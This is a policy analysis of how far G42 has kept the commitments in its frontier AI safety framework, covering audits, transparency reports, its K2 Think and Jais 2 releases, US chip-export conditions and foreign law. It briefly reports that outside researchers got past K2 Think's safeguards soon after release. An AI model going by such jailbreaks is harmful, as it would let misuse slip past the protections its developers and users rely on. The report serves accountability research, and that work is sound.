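G42 planned to introduce the framework in phases. It allowed six months to set up governance and basic security and to define dangerous capabilities, and another six to expand its safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. Other promises must be met every six or twelve months, or for each new model.

| Promise | Due | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up governance, basic security and capability definitions | About August 2025 | Named committee members and written thresholds, but no way to check the security | Shown, except for security |
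| Expand safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring | About February 2026 | General descriptions, no results | Not checkable from outside |
| Internal reports on model capabilities | Every six months | None | Not checkable from outside |
| Internal audits | Every year | None | Not checkable from outside |
| External audits | Every year | No auditor's name, date or findings | Not found |
| Transparency reports | Every year | One, from October 2025 | Shown for 2025, not found for 2026 |
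| Model cards (published descriptions of a model) | With each release | Cards for the main open models | Shown for those models |

Not finding a document does not prove that none exists. G42 may have hired an auditor and kept the findings private.

But the missing audit is the most important gap, because an auditor could check the other promises that outsiders can't. In October 2025, G42 still wrote that it "will conduct" annual external audits. It also listed external auditing among 23 initiatives and said many of them had begun, but didn't specify which ones. If the first year began when the framework was published, the first audit was due by February 2026.

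The transparency report also gives little evidence. At the launch, G42 promised to share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The 2025 edition describes committees, checklists and training at length, and reports that 92% of full-time staff had taken a course on AI risks and ethics. But it contains no test results for biology or hacking, and does not identify any model that G42 assessed under the framework. Some of the oversight was also very new. G42's highest body for responsible AI, the Executive Council, was only "ready to actively engage" two months after the first phase should have ended.

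G42 did launch one tool that could have filled the gap. Its X-Risks Leaderboard, announced with the framework, was meant to openly measure models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Eight months later, the transparency report described G42's leaderboards for medical and Arabic models but did not mention this one.

### G42's new models

The two best-known models that G42 and its partners have released since February 2025 are K2 Think and Jais 2. G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, in September 2025. The university built it by further training an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In December 2025, the university, Inception and Cerebras released Jais 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters.

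G42 shares direct responsibility for Jais 2 because Inception is its subsidiary. K2 Think is a harder case because the university developed it. G42's framework covers its own models, but G42 does not seem to have said whether the framework also covers a model that a partner builds and G42 helps launch.

Anyone can download the weights of both models. The framework permits that only at the lowest security level, so if G42 applied the framework, it must have concluded or presumed that both models were below the thresholds. That was probably right, since neither was among the world's most capable models. K2 Think would also have given a thief or terrorist little that the Alibaba model it was built on didn't already offer.

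The published safety testing of K2 Think covered whether it refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to trick it and protected data. Outside researchers got past its safeguards soon after the release. The published tests measure how well the model's safeguards work, whereas the framework's thresholds depend on what a model could do without them. Neither K2 Think nor Jais 2 appears to have been released with results from the biology and hacking benchmarks that the framework names. G42 may have run those benchmarks privately, and the framework does not clearly require it to publish the scores.

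The framework has therefore probably never forced G42 to change its plans for a model. That isn't a breach, but it means there is no public example of G42 following the rules when doing so required a significant sacrifice.

### What Microsoft and Washington require

The best reason to expect G42 to behave well is that it depends on American technology, and both Microsoft and the US government have attached conditions to its access.

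When Microsoft invested in G42, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). The two companies also signed a binding contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, after consulting the US and Emirati governments. According to Microsoft (2025), the agreement requires both to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers.

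The "responsible AI" item on that list could include model safety. But neither company seems to have published the agreement, and the phrase can also mean little more than fairness, privacy and transparency, which take up most of G42's transparency report. Smith's seat on the board gives Microsoft another way to influence G42, although the framework gives directors no role in decisions about frontier models.

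More is known about the American government's conditions. In November 2025, the government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. G42 must run such chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* lists the environment's main controls, including restricted access, staff screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of systems. In a statement on the wider US-UAE partnership, Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, said that companies receiving the chips would undergo regular audits.

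G42 has also offered to let American officials see how its clusters are used. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, telling Congress that G42 was building a system to "track every token on their cluster". Helberg said this was meant to assure the US that nobody was using the clusters to break American or Emirati law. After US and Emirati officials met in March 2026, the US promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

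The current rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026. It lets G42 and its cloud company, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. To keep this permission, they must either become American companies or apply for a new approval. Other US restrictions on who can use the chips and for what remain in place. The rule does not require G42 to test its models, limit what they can do or follow its safety framework.

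G42 could lose its chips if it let a Chinese company use them, but apparently not if it failed to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The chip conditions overlap somewhat with the framework, since staff screening and separate networks also make model weights harder to steal. G42 may meet part of its security commitments because the US government requires similar measures. The conditions do much less to prevent misuse of a released model, because a model that gives weapons advice can run on secure hardware.

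The US could require an outside audit of G42's framework before renewing the permission when it expires. An audit would be a small burden for G42 compared with losing the chips, and the company seems willing to make large concessions. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report from September 2026 that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. Nothing public suggests that Washington has considered a condition on model safety.

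### The case for doubt

Some critics doubt that the US would use its power over G42 even to protect its own security. Democratic minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee reported that Emirati officials and companies invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company owned by Donald Trump's family, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The UAE's national security adviser, who is also G42's chairman, backed the investment. The staff counted at least ten later Trump administration decisions that benefited the UAE, including on access to chips. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, criticised the July 2026 rule and called on the commerce secretary to testify about its risks to national security, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

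Helberg rejected the suggestion that the investment had bought access to chips, arguing that the US wants to export them anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Model safety plays no role in either account of why G42 got its chips, so which one is right matters little for the framework.

G42's past links to China have worried American politicians since at least January 2024, when Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to investigate them. G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei before Microsoft invested. Helberg has since told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 has cut its ties with China.

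G42 and its executives have responded to these concerns. In October 2025, G42 maintained that its security measures went beyond what the licences required and could prove that chips had not been diverted, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that G42 had spent more than two years building "a solid track record" with its American partners. After the July rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, objected to "inaccurate" commentary and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). These are reasonable answers to the worry about diversion, and the removal of Huawei equipment shows that G42 will make expensive changes when a partner insists. But none of this shows what G42 would do if one of its own models became dangerous.

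G42's closeness to the Emirati state raises a different problem. Its chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, which gives him good reasons to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, perhaps better ones than an ordinary investor has. But he could also have an official interest in hacking, which the framework treats as a danger, because intelligence services use it themselves. The framework's safeguards are mainly against misuse by customers and theft by outsiders.

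No independent Emirati regulator appears to enforce the framework. G42 says a government ministry oversees AI, but the national AI documents it cites are guidelines, principles, a charter and a strategy. G42 also lets its business leaders request temporary exemptions from its general responsible AI policy. It has not said whether they can also get exemptions from the framework, or how many exemptions it has granted.

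Journalists and campaigners inside the UAE would also find it hard to expose a broken promise. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates the country "not free". Someone at G42 who learned that the company had skipped a test could call its anonymous hotline, but would find few local newspapers willing to criticise a company whose chairman is the president's brother. Foreign journalists cover G42, but they write mostly about its chips and its owners.

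### Is the promise cheap?

G42's promise to pause development has not yet required it to give anything up, because its models are well behind the leading ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings can also encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

Other promises in the framework take more effort to keep. An outside audit and an annual report each cost roughly the same whether or not a company's models are dangerous. Reliably doing both would be evidence of G42's sincerity, even for a company far behind the frontier. So far it has published one transparency report and no audit.

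The pause could become expensive if G42 tried to catch up. It is building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The UAE can reportedly import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Much of this computing power will serve American companies, including OpenAI, but G42 could also use some of it to train much larger models of its own. If its security was not good enough, it would then have to decide whether to leave expensive hardware idle.

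### How other signatories have behaved

US companies have also struggled to keep their promises. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so they may judge such changes more harshly than others would.

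Other signatories have done worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had promised to share its test results. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework after releasing Grok 4, which had exceeded the draft's limits for hacking. The French company Mistral, which METR listed as a signatory without a framework, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

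G42 does not appear to have weakened its framework. In December 2025, METR listed update dates for the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but only a publication date for G42's, and no later revision seems to be public. That compares well with the companies that retreated, but G42 has not faced the same temptation, because the four companies that the reviewers criticised had much more capable models and would have lost customers by pausing. An unchanged document can also mean that it is little used. G42 promised to refine the framework continuously as AI advanced, and AI has advanced a great deal since February 2025.

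American companies also have government ties, and the institute's reviewers flagged the industry's growing military work as a new source of harm. These companies differ from G42 most clearly in who can hold them to account. A company in California is subject to state law and American courts, and the press can investigate it freely.

### Whether foreign laws reach G42

Two laws now make frameworks like G42's more than voluntary promises. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the company is based. One way to comply is to sign a code of practice and give regulators a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

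Neither law appears to impose these duties on G42 for the models it has released so far. The EU presumes that a model is powerful enough for these duties to apply if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although regulators can designate smaller ones. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. The largest version of Jais 2, with 70 billion parameters, would have had to read about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, far more than developers of Arabic models normally use. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework.

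G42's new chips could change this quickly. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, training a model on 100,000 of them would pass the EU's training-compute threshold in 28 hours and California's in 12 days. The European rules would then apply to G42 if it offered the model in the EU. It is less certain that California's law would apply to a company in Abu Dhabi, but this would be easier to establish if G42 became an American company to keep its chips.
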